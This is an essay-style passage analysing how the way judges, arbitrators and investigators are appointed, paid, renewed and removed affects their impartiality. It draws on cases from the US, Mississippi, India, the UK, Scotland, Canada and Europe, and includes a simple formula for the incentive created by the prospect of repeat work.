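The first premise restates the rule from *Tumey*, so the county had to argue for an exception. It relied on a 1981 California case in which an agricultural employer objected to a hearing officer whose law firm had represented farm workers, and the leading opinion required proof of actual bias. Werdegar answered that courts had always applied different rules to political sympathies and financial interests. The county also argued that the board's own review of the record cured any bias in the recommendation. But U.S. Supreme Court precedent entitled people to a neutral decision-maker at the first hearing, and the board was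 a poor safeguard for Haas because it had already revoked the licence.

The county then asked the court to weigh the benefit of a stricter procedure against its cost, as courts do when someone demands an extra hearing or more notice. The majority refused, reasoning that a biased judge does a person a different kind of wrong from a judge who makes an honest mistake. It quoted Oliver Wendell Holmes: "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." This reasoning is persuasive about proven bias but less obviously right about a mere risk of bias, which may never harm anyone and which some arrangements reduce at much greater expense than others. The court did not have to address that difficulty directly because it thought the alternatives were cheap.

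Premise three is true of Hyman's income from hearings, but she made her living as a lawyer. Justice Brown, who agreed with the result but dissented from the reasoning, made this point. County counsel had told the court that there had been no other massage hearing in the eight years since this one, so Brown thought Hyman could not realistically have expected more work. The majority replied that Hyman could not have known this when she decided to stay on the case. Nobody had told her that the county would use her only for massage clinics, and the statute under which Green hired her covered county hearings in general. The majority's argument is stronger, because an incentive depends on what a person expects when making the decision.

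The fourth premise had the least evidence. The majority presumed that the county would follow "its own rational self-interest" and prefer officers who ruled for it. Green said he might use Horspool as well as Hyman in future, but Horspool had also recommended revocation. The opinion mentions no officer who had ruled against the county, so it gives no evidence of how the county treated such officers. A county might even have reason to prefer careful officers to friendly ones, since judges had now set aside the revocation of this licence three times. But an officer can be careful about procedure and still give the county the benefit of the doubt on a close question of fact.

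The second premise, that the hope of more work counts as a financial interest, came from older cases about judges who earned their income from fees.

### Mississippi's competing judges

The main case is the Fifth Circuit's *Brown v. Vance* (1981). Mississippi's justice court judges, who tried minor crimes and small civil claims, received fees instead of a salary. When the lawsuits began, a judge earned $6 for each criminal case and $8 for each civil case, and the legislature later raised the fees to $10 and $15. The mayor in *Tumey v. Ohio* earned a fee only when he convicted, whereas a Mississippi judge earned the same fee whoever won. But police officers and creditors could often choose their judge, and could take their next case to a different one.

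The effect was clearest in two counties where each district had two judges. In Jackson, the competing judges had offices a few blocks apart. James Garner, a judge there, testified that he received 276 highway patrol tickets between January and June 1969, while the other judge in his district received 1,239. He said the split was 1,562 to 158 in another district in the county and 160 to none in a third. Garner eventually closed his office for lack of cases.

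Garner had lost business to a competitor, so he was hardly a disinterested witness. The ticket counts do not show why officers preferred one judge, who might, for example, have started on time. The state had attributed uneven caseloads elsewhere to differences in roads, traffic and accident rates, but the Fifth Circuit pointed out that two judges in the same district share the same roads. The court also had evidence that the highway patrol considered an officer's convictions in promotion decisions. It inferred that officers took their tickets to the judge they thought most likely to convict, which is plausible but not the only possible explanation.

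Some judges plainly thought of the people who brought them cases as customers. One bought a radar machine for the highway patrol and claimed it as a business expense. Several deducted lunches with creditors from their taxes. One judge's business card advertised round-the-clock work on bad checks, with the words "SATISFACTION GUARANTEED".

The trial court had upheld the system because creditors sometimes lost and still returned to the same judge, and because the challengers had not overcome the presumption that judges are honest. The Fifth Circuit thought this was the wrong test when a judge's income was at stake. It read *Tumey* as a rule about the system, not the individual judge, so examples of fair judging could not justify a system that tempted judges to be unfair. The court struck down the civil fees throughout the state and the criminal fees in the two counties with competing judges,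 to which the challengers had narrowed their criminal-fee claim.

The Mississippi decision supports the second premise well, since it shows that a flat fee can create an interest in the outcome if one side controls the supply of cases. But its facts were much stronger than those in San Bernardino. Justice Brown noted that the Mississippi judges depended on fees for their "bread and butter", while Hyman had another job. The majority answered that if $10 fees could tempt a judge, a sum large enough to draw an attorney away from regular practice could not be called slight. That comparison leaves out the number of fees. Nobody would bend the law for a single $10 fee, but a busy Mississippi judge collected well over a thousand in six months.

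No such interest existed in *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Medicare case. As the Supreme Court of California noted, the insurers had no money of their own at stake. Their hearing officers were on staff, which at first sight looks worse than a lawyer in private practice taking one case for a county. But to make out a case like the one in Mississippi, the claimants would have needed evidence of a further link, such as the government renewing its contracts with the insurers whose officers refused the most claims.

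### What the hope of more work is worth

A simple formula helps to compare these cases. The financial incentive to rule for the party that does the hiring is roughly:

(chance of rehire after a favourable decision − chance of rehire after an unfavourable one) × expected number of future jobs × fee per job

In a hypothetical case, a hearing officer earns $4,000 and believes she has a 0.8 chance of joining the county's regular list if she rules for the county and a 0.3 chance if she rules against it. Joining the list would bring her ten more jobs at the same fee. She therefore expects to gain an average of 0.5 × 10 × $4,000, or $20,000, by ruling for the county, which is five times her present fee. A rule that covered only her present fee would not address this incentive, because that fee is the same whichever way she rules.

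The estimate depends heavily on how many more hearings she expects. If she expects one instead of ten, the incentive falls to $2,000, which is close to how Justice Brown saw the case. The majority believed Hyman could reasonably have expected more, and most of their disagreement is about that number.

The fee also overstates the gain for someone with other work. If the officer would otherwise earn $3,500 in the same hours, each extra job is worth only $500 to her and the incentive is $2,500. A lawyer with a full practice may therefore gain little from the county's work, while a retired lawyer or a specialist who only does hearings may gain a lot. The Mississippi judges' position was closer to the specialist's. A state commission reported in 1970 that they received $4 for each traffic ticket. At that rate, the judge with 1,562 tickets would have earned about $5,600 more in six months than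 the judge with 158.

The difference between the two chances of rehire matters most in the formula. A party can rehire the same person for years without creating any incentive to please it, if that person would get the work whatever they decided. A salaried judge of the state hearings office is roughly in that position, and so were the Medicare officers, as far as anyone showed. The formula also covers only money. We can't use it to work out how many reviewers would give in to a $20,000 incentive, or whether a reviewer who felt no temptation was chosen for already having sympathetic views.

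The Supreme Court of California suggested several remedies. A county could reduce the number of future jobs by barring a temporary officer from another appointment for long enough to remove the temptation, perhaps after letting that person hear every case that arose during a set term. Or it could keep rulings from affecting who gets the next case by appointing a panel of lawyers who take cases in a fixed rotation. The court also pointed to the existing options of creating a permanent county hearing office or contracting with the state for a judge. It did not prescribe any of these remedies, and thought that none of them would cost much.

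Justice Brown asked how long the waiting period would have to be if even $10 was enough to tempt an officer. Her question has no precise answer, but a county that uses a rotation does not need one. However, a rotation works only while the panel stays the same. If the county can drop strict officers from the panel each January, it is still choosing who decides its cases, through the list rather than case by case.

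Two earlier cases about lists show that judges can disagree on this point. In *Linney v. Turpen* (1996), a California Court of Appeal case, San Francisco's airport had suspended a police officer for lying to a lieutenant about a lost bracelet. The airport chose and paid the hearing officer, but had to take him from an outside organisation or from a list certified by the city's civil service commission. The commission advertised for candidates, required experience and let employees challenge a name before it was added to the list. The lead opinion called the repeat-work argument "an interesting theory" but rejected it, partly because the employee had raised it too late and partly because the city's choice was restricted.

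Some years earlier, in *Hudson*, a federal appeals court had considered a Chicago teachers' union whose president picked an arbitrator from a list accredited by a state board. The court found that paying the arbitrator for each case created a financial interest in pleasing the union. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed on narrower grounds. The California Court of Appeal distinguished *Hudson* because the union controlled its whole procedure, while the airport did not and its decisions were open to review in court. Those safeguards give some protection against an unqualified or openly partisan officer, but they don't remove the incentive to please the employer, because a vetted officer on an accredited list still wants the next case and the employer still decides who gets it.

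### Choosing a judge through an election

The formula does not explain *Caperton v. Massey* (2009). A West Virginia jury had ordered the A. T. Massey Coal Company to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his companies. Before the appeal reached the state's supreme court, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, set out to replace one of its justices. He gave the legal maximum of $1,000 to the campaign of the challenger, Brent Benjamin. He also gave almost $2.5 million to a political group that opposed the sitting justice, and spent about $500,000 on his own advertising and mailings. In total, he spent more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won with about 53% of the vote, refused several requests to withdraw from the Massey case, and twice joined 3–2 majorities that overturned the award.

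Benjamin had a 12-year term, so he could not expect Blankenship to rehire him any time soon. With the number of future jobs close to zero, the formula gives an incentive of about zero. Justice Kennedy, writing for five members of the U.S. Supreme Court, relied instead on the debt of gratitude that a judge might feel towards the person who had done most to put him on the court. A long fixed term protects a reviewer against the influence of hoping for another appointment, but not against gratitude for the current one.

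The majority held that the risk of actual bias is serious when someone with a personal stake in a pending or imminent case had "a significant and disproportionate influence" in placing the judge on it. It told courts to consider the contribution's size relative to the total raised and spent in the election, and its apparent effect on the result. Timing mattered a great deal because Blankenship knew that the appeal was coming and that the winner of the election would probably hear it. The majority stressed that these facts were extreme and that most campaign contributions would not disqualify a judge.

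Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, thought the rule too vague to apply. He listed 40 questions that it left open, including how much money is too much, whether it matters if the judge has since ruled against the donor, and what happens if the money came from a trade association. He also doubted that Blankenship had chosen the judge. He noted that Benjamin did not control the advertising, that the sitting justice had damaged his own campaign with a widely mocked speech, and that newspapers had endorsed Benjamin. Roberts predicted that litigants would accuse judges of bias far more often, which would harm confidence in the courts more than the occasional bad case.

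He was right that the test has no clear boundary. The majority in effect replied that a court can recognise an extreme case without knowing where the line falls, and judges reason this way about many other standards. His doubts about causation seem stronger, since a court can only guess what decided an election with more than 700,000 votes. But Benjamin could feel grateful for the money without knowing whether it had decided the election.

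The West Virginia court reheard the appeal without Benjamin and again ruled for Massey. Caperton was entitled to a court that his opponent had not helped to select, even if that court ruled against him, so the second ruling does not justify Benjamin's decision to hear the case.

### Why each side may name an arbitrator

Commercial arbitration seems to break all these rules. In a typical large case, each side names one arbitrator, pays half of the costs and may well appoint the same person again in a later case. The two arbitrators, or an institution, then choose a third, who presides. People who would be outraged if a litigant hired the judge accept this arrangement without much difficulty.

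Letting each party name one arbitrator is accepted because the two appointments counterbalance each other. Even if each appointed arbitrator always votes for the party that named them, their votes cancel out and the presiding arbitrator decides the case alone. The parties have then paid for three arbitrators and received one neutral judgment, which is wasteful but fair. This protection depends on each side having the same number of appointees and on the presiding arbitrator being neutral, but it doesn't require the appointees to be impartial. If one side names two of the three arbitrators, its appointees can decide the case without the third.

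A party can defeat the counterbalance while formally letting the other side keep its appointment. In *Hooters of America v. Phillips* (1999), Annette Phillips, a bartender in South Carolina, said that an official of the Hooters restaurant chain had sexually harassed her. The company tried to send her claim to arbitration under an agreement it had required employees to sign. Hooters' rules let the employee and the company each name one arbitrator, and those two picked the third. However, the employee's arbitrator and the third both had to come from a list that Hooters alone drew up.

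The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit noted that nothing stopped Hooters from putting its own managers on the list, or from removing arbitrators who had ruled against it. Other rules also favored the company, such as one that required the employee, but not Hooters, to disclose witnesses in advance. The court held that Hooters had promised a fair arbitration and broken that promise by writing such rules, so Phillips could cancel the agreement and go to court. The court said that American courts had few doubts about arbitration between willing parties, but it thought this procedure could hardly be called arbitration.

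### India's railway arbitrators

Indian courts took several more years to reach a similar conclusion about lists, partly because one party was often the state. Government bodies routinely wrote contracts that let their own officials appoint the arbitrator. In 2014 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, recommended automatically disqualifying arbitrators who had certain relationships to a party. It rejected one member's proposal to exempt the state, adding that a state party had an even heavier duty to appoint someone impartial. Parliament changed the law in 2015. The parties can still waive the disqualification, but only in writing and after the dispute has arisen, when they know what they are giving up.

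The amendment disqualified certain people from acting as arbitrators but did not say whether they could appoint one. In *TRF* (2017), the purchase order sent disputes to the buyer's managing director or his nominee, and he nominated a former Supreme Court judge. The court objected because the director had made the appointment, not because it doubted the judge's integrity. It held that since the director could not decide the case himself, he could not do so through a nominee. The government's lawyers later attacked this reasoning, with some justification, since an arbitrator exercises independent judgment and does not act as the director's agent.

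The Supreme Court gave a better reason in *Perkins Eastman* (2019), one that does not depend on treating the arbitrator as anyone's agent. The clause in that case let the chairman of a public company appoint the sole arbitrator but not serve as arbitrator. The Court held that someone with an interest in the dispute should not be able to influence its course through the power to appoint. When both sides name an arbitrator, any advantage one gains "would get counter-balanced by equal power with the other party", but nothing offsets that advantage when only one side has the power.

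Within weeks, the court upheld an arrangement in which one side's choice was a weak counterbalance to the other's. The clause is quoted in full in the Supreme Court of India's *Central Organisation for Railway Electrification v. M/s ECI SPIC SMO MCML (JV)* (2024), usually called CORE. Indian Railways sent the contractor the names of at least four retired railway officers, and the contractor suggested at least two of them. The railway's general manager then appointed at least one of those as the contractor's nominee, filled the remaining places himself, and decided who would preside.

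The contractor's power to suggest names was far weaker than the general manager's power to appoint, although three judges thought in 2019 that the first balanced the second. With a list of four, the contractor could exclude two officers from one of the three seats. The manager controlled the other two seats, and the clause did not prevent him from giving them to the officers the contractor had passed over. Everyone on the list was also a former railway employee. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The End of the Unilateral Appointment Saga in India* (2025) therefore describes the panel as unilaterally curated.

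In 2021, a different bench of three judges disagreed with the ruling and asked for a larger bench to decide the question. Five judges of the Supreme Court of India did so on 8 November 2024, with Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud writing for a majority of three. The majority held that the parties must have equal treatment when they appoint the tribunal as well as during the hearing. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Equality in public-private contracts*, the majority accepted a counterbalance only where both sides make a genuine choice, which a list written by one of them does not allow.

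Public companies may still keep a panel of potential arbitrators and offer it to the other side, but they may not require the other side to choose from it, according to Tax Management India's summary of the court's conclusions. The majority also held that giving a government body the power to appoint a sole arbitrator, or most of a tribunal, violates the constitutional guarantee of equality. It applied its ruling only to future appointments, which left a large number of past ones unaffected.

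This departed from *Voestalpine* (2017), in which Delhi's metro company had made its supplier choose an arbitrator from a list of five engineers. The judges suspected that the company might have "picked up its own favourites", and told it to write a longer list that included lawyers, accountants and private engineers. A longer list gives the other side a better chance of finding someone it trusts, but the company still decides who is on it. An arbitrator who wants to stay on the list has the same reason to please the company as one who wants another case.

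The two remaining judges wrote separately. Justice Hrishikesh Roy agreed that equal treatment applies to appointments, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Clauses permitting unilateral appointment of arbitrators invalid, says SC*. Justice P. S. Narasimha saw "certain difficulty" in extending the statute's equality clause that far, and would have based the duty to set up an impartial tribunal on contract law and the rest of the arbitration statute. Both objected to bringing constitutional and administrative law into private arbitration, and neither would declare every unilateral appointment invalid in advance.

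Their caution is partly practical. Indian finance companies put arbitration clauses in their standard loan contracts and appoint the arbitrator themselves when a borrower defaults. If both sides had to agree on an arbitrator or go to court for one in every small case, the appointment could take more effort than resolving the dispute. The Supreme Court Observer suggests that arbitral institutions could make the appointments in routine cases, which would keep the procedure cheap without leaving the choice to the lender. One-sided appointment also probably does the most harm in small loan cases, because the lender, unlike the borrower, can offer an arbitrator hundreds of future cases.

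The government has since treated the question as settled. Two weeks after the decision, its lawyer conceded that one of its pending petitions could not succeed under the ruling (Supreme Court of India, 2024). In a later case, both sides agreed that the ruling covered their dispute, and the court referred it by consent (Supreme Court of India, 2025). Because these orders rest on concessions, they do not explain how the ruling applies to harder cases, such as when a statute itself sends claims against the government to an arbitrator on the government's staff. The five judges left that question open.

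### Overlapping appointments

An insurer and its customer may have equal power in a single dispute, where each names one arbitrator, but very unequal power over time. The insurer may appoint arbitrators every month, while the customer may do so only once. Only the insurer can therefore offer steady work, both to its own appointee and to anyone who hopes to preside in future cases.

The UK Supreme Court considered this kind of imbalance in *Halliburton v Chubb* (2020). Halliburton had worked on the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. It settled claims for about $1.1 billion and asked its insurer, Chubb, to pay part of that. Chubb refused, and the dispute went to arbitration in London. Each side named an arbitrator. The two arbitrators could not agree on a third, so the High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison, one of the candidates Chubb had proposed.

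About six months later, Rokison accepted an appointment from Chubb itself in a claim by the rig's owner, Transocean, over the same explosion. He told Transocean about the Halliburton case but did not tell Halliburton about the new one. Halliburton found out and asked a court to remove him.

Halliburton had two reasons to worry. Chubb could give Rokison the fee from a second appointment, and Halliburton could not. Chubb could also learn from the Transocean case how he reacted to its arguments, and could show him evidence there that Halliburton would never see or have a chance to answer. An equal say in choosing the first tribunal does not correct that.

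The court held that an arbitrator in this position has a legal duty to disclose the overlapping appointment, and that Rokison had broken it. It still refused to remove him, because by the time a judge heard Halliburton's application, a fair-minded observer would have known that the law on disclosure had been unclear, that Rokison had apparently made an honest oversight, and that the later cases would probably end on preliminary points with little overlap in the evidence. The court also accepted that in shipping and commodity arbitration, where a small group of specialists hears most disputes, parties expect overlapping appointments and arbitrators may not need to disclose each one.

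Halliburton had a right to information that it did not receive, and the outcome left it without a remedy. That is uncomfortable, but removing an arbitrator for every missed disclosure would give a losing party an easy way to restart its case. Parliament wrote the duty of disclosure into the Arbitration Act 2025. Disclosure lets a party object in time, but it does not change who can offer the arbitrator more work.

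### Should parties appoint arbitrators at all?

Jan Paulsson, a prominent international arbitrator, argued in a 2010 lecture, *Moral Hazard in International Dispute Resolution*, that parties should not appoint their own arbitrators. In his view, arbitration depends on both sides trusting the tribunal, and a party has no reason to trust someone its opponent picked in order to win. He proposed that the parties choose every arbitrator jointly or let a neutral institution choose.

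Paulsson and his allies cited dissenting opinions as evidence. Albert Jan van den Berg, another leading arbitrator, examined about 150 decisions in disputes between foreign investors and states. He counted 34 dissents by party-appointed arbitrators, almost all favouring the party that had appointed the dissenter. If appointment had no connection with voting, one would expect many dissents to favour the other party.

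Charles Brower and Charles Rosenberg defended the practice in a 2013 article, *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*. They argued that parties accept an adverse award more readily if they helped choose the tribunal. A state that distrusts foreign lawyers, for instance, can make sure at least one arbitrator understands its legal system and explains it to the others. They also disputed Paulsson's assumption that institutions are neutral. The officials who make appointments have their own favourites and rarely explain their choices, and the parties can't easily hold them to account.

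The dissents are weaker evidence of bias than they first appear. On van den Berg's figures, more than three quarters of the decisions had no dissent, so in most cases the losing side's arbitrator accepted the result or at least didn't object openly. A dissent also doesn't show why the arbitrator disagreed. An arbitrator who always reads investment treaties narrowly will attract appointments from states and dissent when a state loses, without changing a view to please anyone. Still, some of the influence may never appear in a dissent, because an arbitrator can agree to a unanimous award in exchange for lower damages. Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev later tried to separate bias from arbitrators' existing views in an experiment, which found some bias towards the appointing side.

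It makes little difference to the other party whether its opponent's arbitrator is loyal or merely like-minded. Its own appointee offsets either one, provided that the parties have similar knowledge of the candidates and similar amounts of future work to offer. Two multinational companies with experienced lawyers roughly meet that condition, so Paulsson's proposal would take away a choice they both value for a fairly small gain. His argument is much stronger when a frequent litigant faces someone who will appoint an arbitrator once in a lifetime.

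Even when an institution appoints the arbitrator, its own ties need scrutiny, because it also has customers. A bank that writes an arbitration clause into millions of credit-card contracts chooses which institution will handle the disputes, and can choose another one next year. The National Arbitration Forum once administered a large share of American consumer debt cases. In 2009, Minnesota's attorney general sued it for concealing its ties to the debt-collection industry, and within days it agreed to stop taking consumer cases.

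## Judges, prosecutors and investigators appointed by the executive

Governments are parties to nearly every criminal prosecution and to most disputes about tax, planning and immigration. In many countries they also appoint the judges who hear these cases. Courts almost everywhere accept this arrangement, although it looks alarming under the reasoning in the San Bernardino case, because one side chooses and pays the judge and will always have cases in court.

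Courts generally allow judges to hear cases involving the government that appointed them, partly because somebody has to appoint judges and the alternatives create ties of their own. Where judges are elected, a litigant can spend money to sway voters, as happened in West Virginia, and judges who pick their own successors answer to nobody outside the profession. A more important reason is that a judge with a long and secure term has little left to hope for or fear from the government. Such a judge will also hear thousands of cases that nobody could foresee when the appointment was made, so a minister can rarely choose someone with a particular dispute in mind. The judge may still feel grateful to the minister or share the minister's outlook, but courts generally tolerate this.

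They become much less tolerant if the government can end or renew a judge's job as it pleases, if the official who appoints the judge also runs the prosecution, or if the government broke its own rules to appoint a particular judge.

### Three conditions of independence

In 1982 a provincial judge in Ontario declined to hear a driving case until a higher court had decided whether he was independent of the government. The provincial cabinet set his salary, and the attorney general was responsible for both prosecutions and the administration of the courts. The case reached the Supreme Court of Canada as *Valente v. The Queen* (1985). Justice Le Dain, writing for a unanimous court, set out what security of tenure, financial security and institutional independence require.

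Security of tenure means that the government may remove a judge only for cause, after an independent review in which the judge can respond. The term can run until retirement, for a fixed number of years or only for one task, as long as the government, or whoever else made the appointment, cannot interfere with it at will or without good reason. A reviewer hired for a single case can therefore have security of tenure. Financial security means that the law establishes the judge's right to a salary and pension, so a minister cannot cut them after an unwelcome judgment. Institutional independence covers only administrative matters that directly affect judging, such as assigning cases, so the government may own the building and employ the clerks.

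Beaudoin reports that the court found the Ontario judges met all three conditions. Le Dain set a minimum standard and accepted that a province could protect its judges better than Ontario did. A tribunal that falls below the minimum fails the test even if it has behaved fairly, because the accused is entitled to this minimum protection as well as to fair treatment.

### Scotland's temporary sheriffs

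Sheriffs are the judges of Scotland's local courts. By 1999 Scotland had 110 permanent sheriffs and 129 temporary ones, and the temporary sheriffs did just under a quarter of the work, measured in court days. Hugh Starrs and James Chalmers went on trial before a temporary sheriff in Linlithgow that May. They argued that he was not the independent tribunal that the European Convention on Human Rights requires, though they did not complain about his conduct.

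The High Court of Justiciary's *Hugh Latta Starrs and James Wilson Chalmers v. Procurator Fiscal, Linlithgow* (1999), better known as *Starrs v Ruxton*, describes how temporary sheriffs got and kept their jobs. The Lord Advocate, a government minister who also headed the prosecution service, decided whom to appoint after consulting senior judges. Each commission lasted one year, and the government could recall it at any time. Officials could also stop booking a sheriff, who was paid only for days booked. Many temporary sheriffs hoped for a permanent post, and the Lord Advocate had a central role in those appointments too.

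The Solicitor General, representing the government, defended the system by describing how it worked in practice. Nobody had recalled a commission since May 1997. Renewal was "virtually automatic" for sheriffs who were under 65, had sat for at least 20 days that year and had done nothing to cast doubt on their fitness. The Lord Advocate had no say in where a temporary sheriff sat or which cases came up there.

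Lord Cullen, who gave the leading opinion, thought it "spurious" to argue that the power of recall was unimportant because the government had not used it. A government that disliked a sheriff could let the commission expire in December instead of recalling it. The Solicitor General could not explain the one-year term. He suggested that it prevented a surplus of temporary sheriffs, but their number had more than doubled since 1985, and Lord Cullen inferred that the short term served to keep control over individuals. The age limit was also only a policy, which the Lord Advocate had introduced in 1998 and could waive. The Law Society of Scotland's *The demise of the temporary sheriff* reports that three temporary sheriffs learned that they would keep their commissions despite reaching 65.

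The court held that temporary sheriffs were not independent. Lord Reed, who agreed with Lord Cullen, described the sheriffs' hopes and fears about renewal as a relationship of dependency. On the government's account, sheriffs' rulings hardly affected their chances of renewal, so they would have had almost no financial incentive to please the Lord Advocate. But that account covered little more than two years, and a new Lord Advocate would not have been bound by it. The accused knew even less about renewals than the sheriff did. The court was right to want a legal guarantee, although under its approach a government gets no credit for genuine restraint.

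A short term does not always disqualify a judge. The European Commission of Human Rights, which used to screen cases for the European Court, had accepted an army officer who joined a military court for one month. Nobody could remove him during that month, and the judges' deliberations were secret. A sheriff appointed for one year who hopes for ten renewals and then a permanent post has far more reason to please the government than an officer who expects to return to his regiment after a month. The power to renew an appointment can therefore harm a judge's independence more than a short term does.

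Review by an independent court can also make up for weak tenure. In *Bryan* (1995), an English planning case, a minister could dismiss the inspector at any time, and the minister's own policies might be in dispute. The European Court therefore questioned the inspector's independence, but it found no violation of the Convention because the High Court could review the decision.

The Scottish ruling caused a lot of disruption. In 2001 the Privy Council quashed the convictions or sentences of four more defendants, according to *David Cameron Millar v Procurator Fiscal (Elgin)* (2001), a case summary from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association. Six years later, five Scottish judges decided that human rights legislation protected convictions by temporary sheriffs from challenge. By then, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Temp sheriffs immune after all* (2007), courts had quashed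 scores of them. The Scottish Parliament had meanwhile replaced temporary sheriffs with part-time ones. Ministers still appointed them, but their five-year terms were normally renewed automatically and only a tribunal could remove them.

### Military judges

In 1990 Alexander Findlay, a British soldier who had developed post-traumatic stress disorder after the Falklands War, threatened members of his unit with a pistol. He pleaded guilty before a court-martial. A senior officer, the convening officer, had decided which charges to bring and appointed the prosecutor. He also chose the members of the court, all of them junior to him and under his command. He could dissolve the court during the trial, and its sentence took effect only when he confirmed it.

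In *Findlay v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights held that Findlay's court-martial was neither independent nor impartial. It considered how the members were appointed, how long they served, what protected them from outside pressure and whether the court-martial appeared independent. The convening officer's power to choose the members was far more serious because his rank allowed him to give them orders, which a civilian minister normally can't do to a judge he or she appoints. By the time of the ruling, Parliament had passed a law dividing the convening officer's functions among separate people.

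The U.S. Supreme Court was more accepting of military judges in *Weiss v. United States* (1994). Two Marines who had pleaded guilty argued that their judges lacked independence because the judges had no fixed terms. The Judge Advocate General, the senior lawyer of each military service, assigned the judges and could move them to other work. The justices unanimously upheld the convictions. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that a fixed term is one way to protect independence and that Congress had found others. The Judge Advocate General had no stake in any particular trial. The commander who convened the court-martial could not write the judge's performance reports, and anyone who tried to coerce the court committed an offence. An appeal court of civilians with 15-year terms could correct abuses.

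Rehnquist also deferred heavily to Congress, asking whether the arguments for fixed terms were weighty enough to override the balance it had struck. That test is much harder for a defendant to meet than the usual test of whether a judge might be tempted. The safeguards were weakest in protecting judges' careers. The rules forbade the Judge Advocate General to reassign judges because of their rulings, but a judge who suspected this would have found it very hard to prove. Two years earlier, in *Généreux* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada had applied the *Valente* conditions to a court-martial and reached the opposite conclusion. It objected, among other things, that a superior appointed the military judge for one trial at a time, so that rulings could affect the judge's later career.

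### Faults in the appointment procedure

Secure tenure protects everyone in office, including those the government appointed improperly. Two European cases from 2019 and 2020 therefore concerned how the judges had been appointed.

In *A.K.* (2019), Polish judges challenged their early retirement under a new law, which sent their cases to a new disciplinary chamber of the Supreme Court. Poland's president appointed the chamber's members from candidates proposed by a judicial council. Judges had previously elected most of the council's members, but parliament had cut short those members' terms and begun choosing their successors itself.

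The Court of Justice of the European Union said that appointment by a president does not make judges dependent on him if he cannot influence them afterwards. A council that proposes the candidates can limit his choice, but only if it is independent of the government and parliament. Otherwise its proposals resemble the list of arbitrators that Hooters drew up for its own disputes with employees. The EU court told the Polish judges to consider the circumstances together, including that the chamber contained only new appointees and had sole jurisdiction over the retirement cases. About two weeks later, Poland's Supreme Court ruled that the council was not independent and that the chamber was not a proper court.

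*Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020) arose from the appointment of 15 judges to Iceland's new Court of Appeal. An expert committee ranked the candidates, but the justice minister replaced four of its top 15 with lower-ranked candidates, without investigating or explaining the changes as Icelandic law required. Parliament then approved the whole list in a single vote, though the law required a separate vote on each candidate. One of the four replacements, whom the committee had ranked 18th, helped decide the appeal of a man convicted of driving offences.

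The European Court of Human Rights held that the man had not had a hearing before a "tribunal established by law". It asked whether the government had clearly broken its own law, whether the rule it broke was fundamental to the appointment procedure, and whether the national courts had dealt with the breach effectively. Iceland's Supreme Court had already found that the minister broke the law, but had let the conviction stand. The European judges did not have to decide whether the appeal judge, who had permanent tenure, favoured the government. The rule is strict because it can invalidate a decision by a competent judge whose job is secure. The European Court limited it to serious breaches and said that legal certainty would count for more as time passed.

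### Prosecutors who investigate the government

Full independence is harder to defend for investigators than for courts, because investigators have to decide whom to pursue. In the United States, the attorney general appointed Archibald Cox in May 1973 to investigate President Nixon's associates in the Watergate scandal. When Cox insisted on obtaining the president's tape recordings that October, Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next most senior official carried out the order. The executive also appointed Cox's successor, Leon Jaworski, but new rules allowed his dismissal only for extraordinary improprieties and with the agreement of leading members of Congress. Jaworski obtained the tapes, and Nixon resigned.

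Congress later moved the choice of prosecutor outside the executive. Under a 1978 law, if the attorney general found reasonable grounds to investigate a senior official further, he had to ask a panel of three judges to appoint an independent counsel. The panel also defined the scope of the investigation. Only the attorney general could remove the counsel, and only for good cause or incapacity. The judges could not sit in cases involving a counsel they had appointed.

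Theodore Olson, a Justice Department official, challenged the law after the panel appointed Alexia Morrison to investigate whether he had misled Congress. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law 7–1. The Constitution lets Congress give courts the power to appoint "inferior officers", and the majority thought Morrison was one because she had a single task, a limited jurisdiction and a superior who could dismiss her for good cause. It also concluded that the restriction on dismissal did not prevent the president from doing his constitutional duty. Morrison eventually decided not to prosecute Olson.

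Justice Scalia, the only dissenter, argued that prosecution belongs entirely to the president and that the counsel in practice answered to no one. An ordinary prosecutor has to spread a limited budget over many suspects, while an independent counsel starts with one and can spend years looking for an offence. The president suffers politically if an ordinary prosecutor abuses the job. But if the judges chose an independent counsel hostile to the administration, Scalia wrote, voters would have nobody to punish for it.

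He overstated the point, since the attorney general decided whether to request a counsel and could dismiss one for misconduct. But losing all sense of proportion was probably not good cause for dismissing an honest counsel. In the 1990s, Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton began with an Arkansas land deal and grew to cover Clinton's relationship with an intern, although the attorney general and the panel approved the extensions. By 1999, few politicians in either party still supported the law, and Congress let it expire.

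### Why removal can matter more than appointment

An official who can remove an appointee, as well as choose one, depends less on guessing correctly how candidates will behave. Suppose a president who wants a lenient investigator has a 60% chance of appointing one. If he can also dismiss a strict investigator after the first unwelcome finding and choose again, the chance rises to 84%, and a second replacement raises it to about 94%. These figures don't count investigators who become more lenient to avoid dismissal.

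The power to remove a reviewer can affect them even if nobody uses it. Using it openly can provoke a backlash, as when Cox's dismissal turned much of the public against Nixon. Letting a one-year commission lapse attracts less attention, because the government doesn't have to announce anything. A renewable term can therefore be a greater threat to impartiality than an explicit power of dismissal, if the reviewer wants to stay.

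Appointment matters more when the government can predict a candidate's decisions well and the term is long. A president who knows a judge's record can influence decisions for decades without speaking to the judge again. In the Polish case, guaranteeing the new judges' jobs would have made the problem permanent. Tenure is therefore most useful when the appointment was reasonably fair.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

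The U.S. Supreme Court recently restricted the use of tenure to protect officials from the president. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By statute, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of these grounds and told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

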